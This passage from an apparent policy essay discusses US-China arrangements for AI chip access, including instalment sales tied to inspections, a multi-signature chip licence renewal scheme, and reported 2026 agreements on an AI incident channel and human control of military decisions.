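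Clayton and colleagues' model of dominant suppliers suggests that the United States could gain from limiting its own discretion over chip sales. Congress could pass a law entitling countries that meet published safety standards to buy chips. The chips could also come in yearly instalments, each after a successful inspection. China would then risk at most a year of compliance without receiving chips in return, and the United States would risk supplying at most a year's chips without continued compliance.

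Aarne and Petrie describe a technical alternative in which chips would need a regularly renewed operating licence, and a signature from any one of several major states would be enough to renew it. The United States could not then switch off Chinese data centres on its own. But if China were one of the signatories, it could always renew its own licences, so the other states could not punish it even by acting together. If every signature were required, any one state could shut down all the chips. Requiring three signatures out of five would avoid both problems, provided that each side trusted enough of the others.

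So far the two governments have agreed on much less. After their September 2026 summit, they announced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, Associated Press). *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes mistrust and American accusations of AI theft as obstacles even to these steps. In Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions, but neither side explained how this would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

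An incident channel requires no inspections or chips, so it can keep working during a dispute over export licences. It could also give officials from both countries practice in sharing sensitive information before either country has to let the other's inspectors into a data centre.
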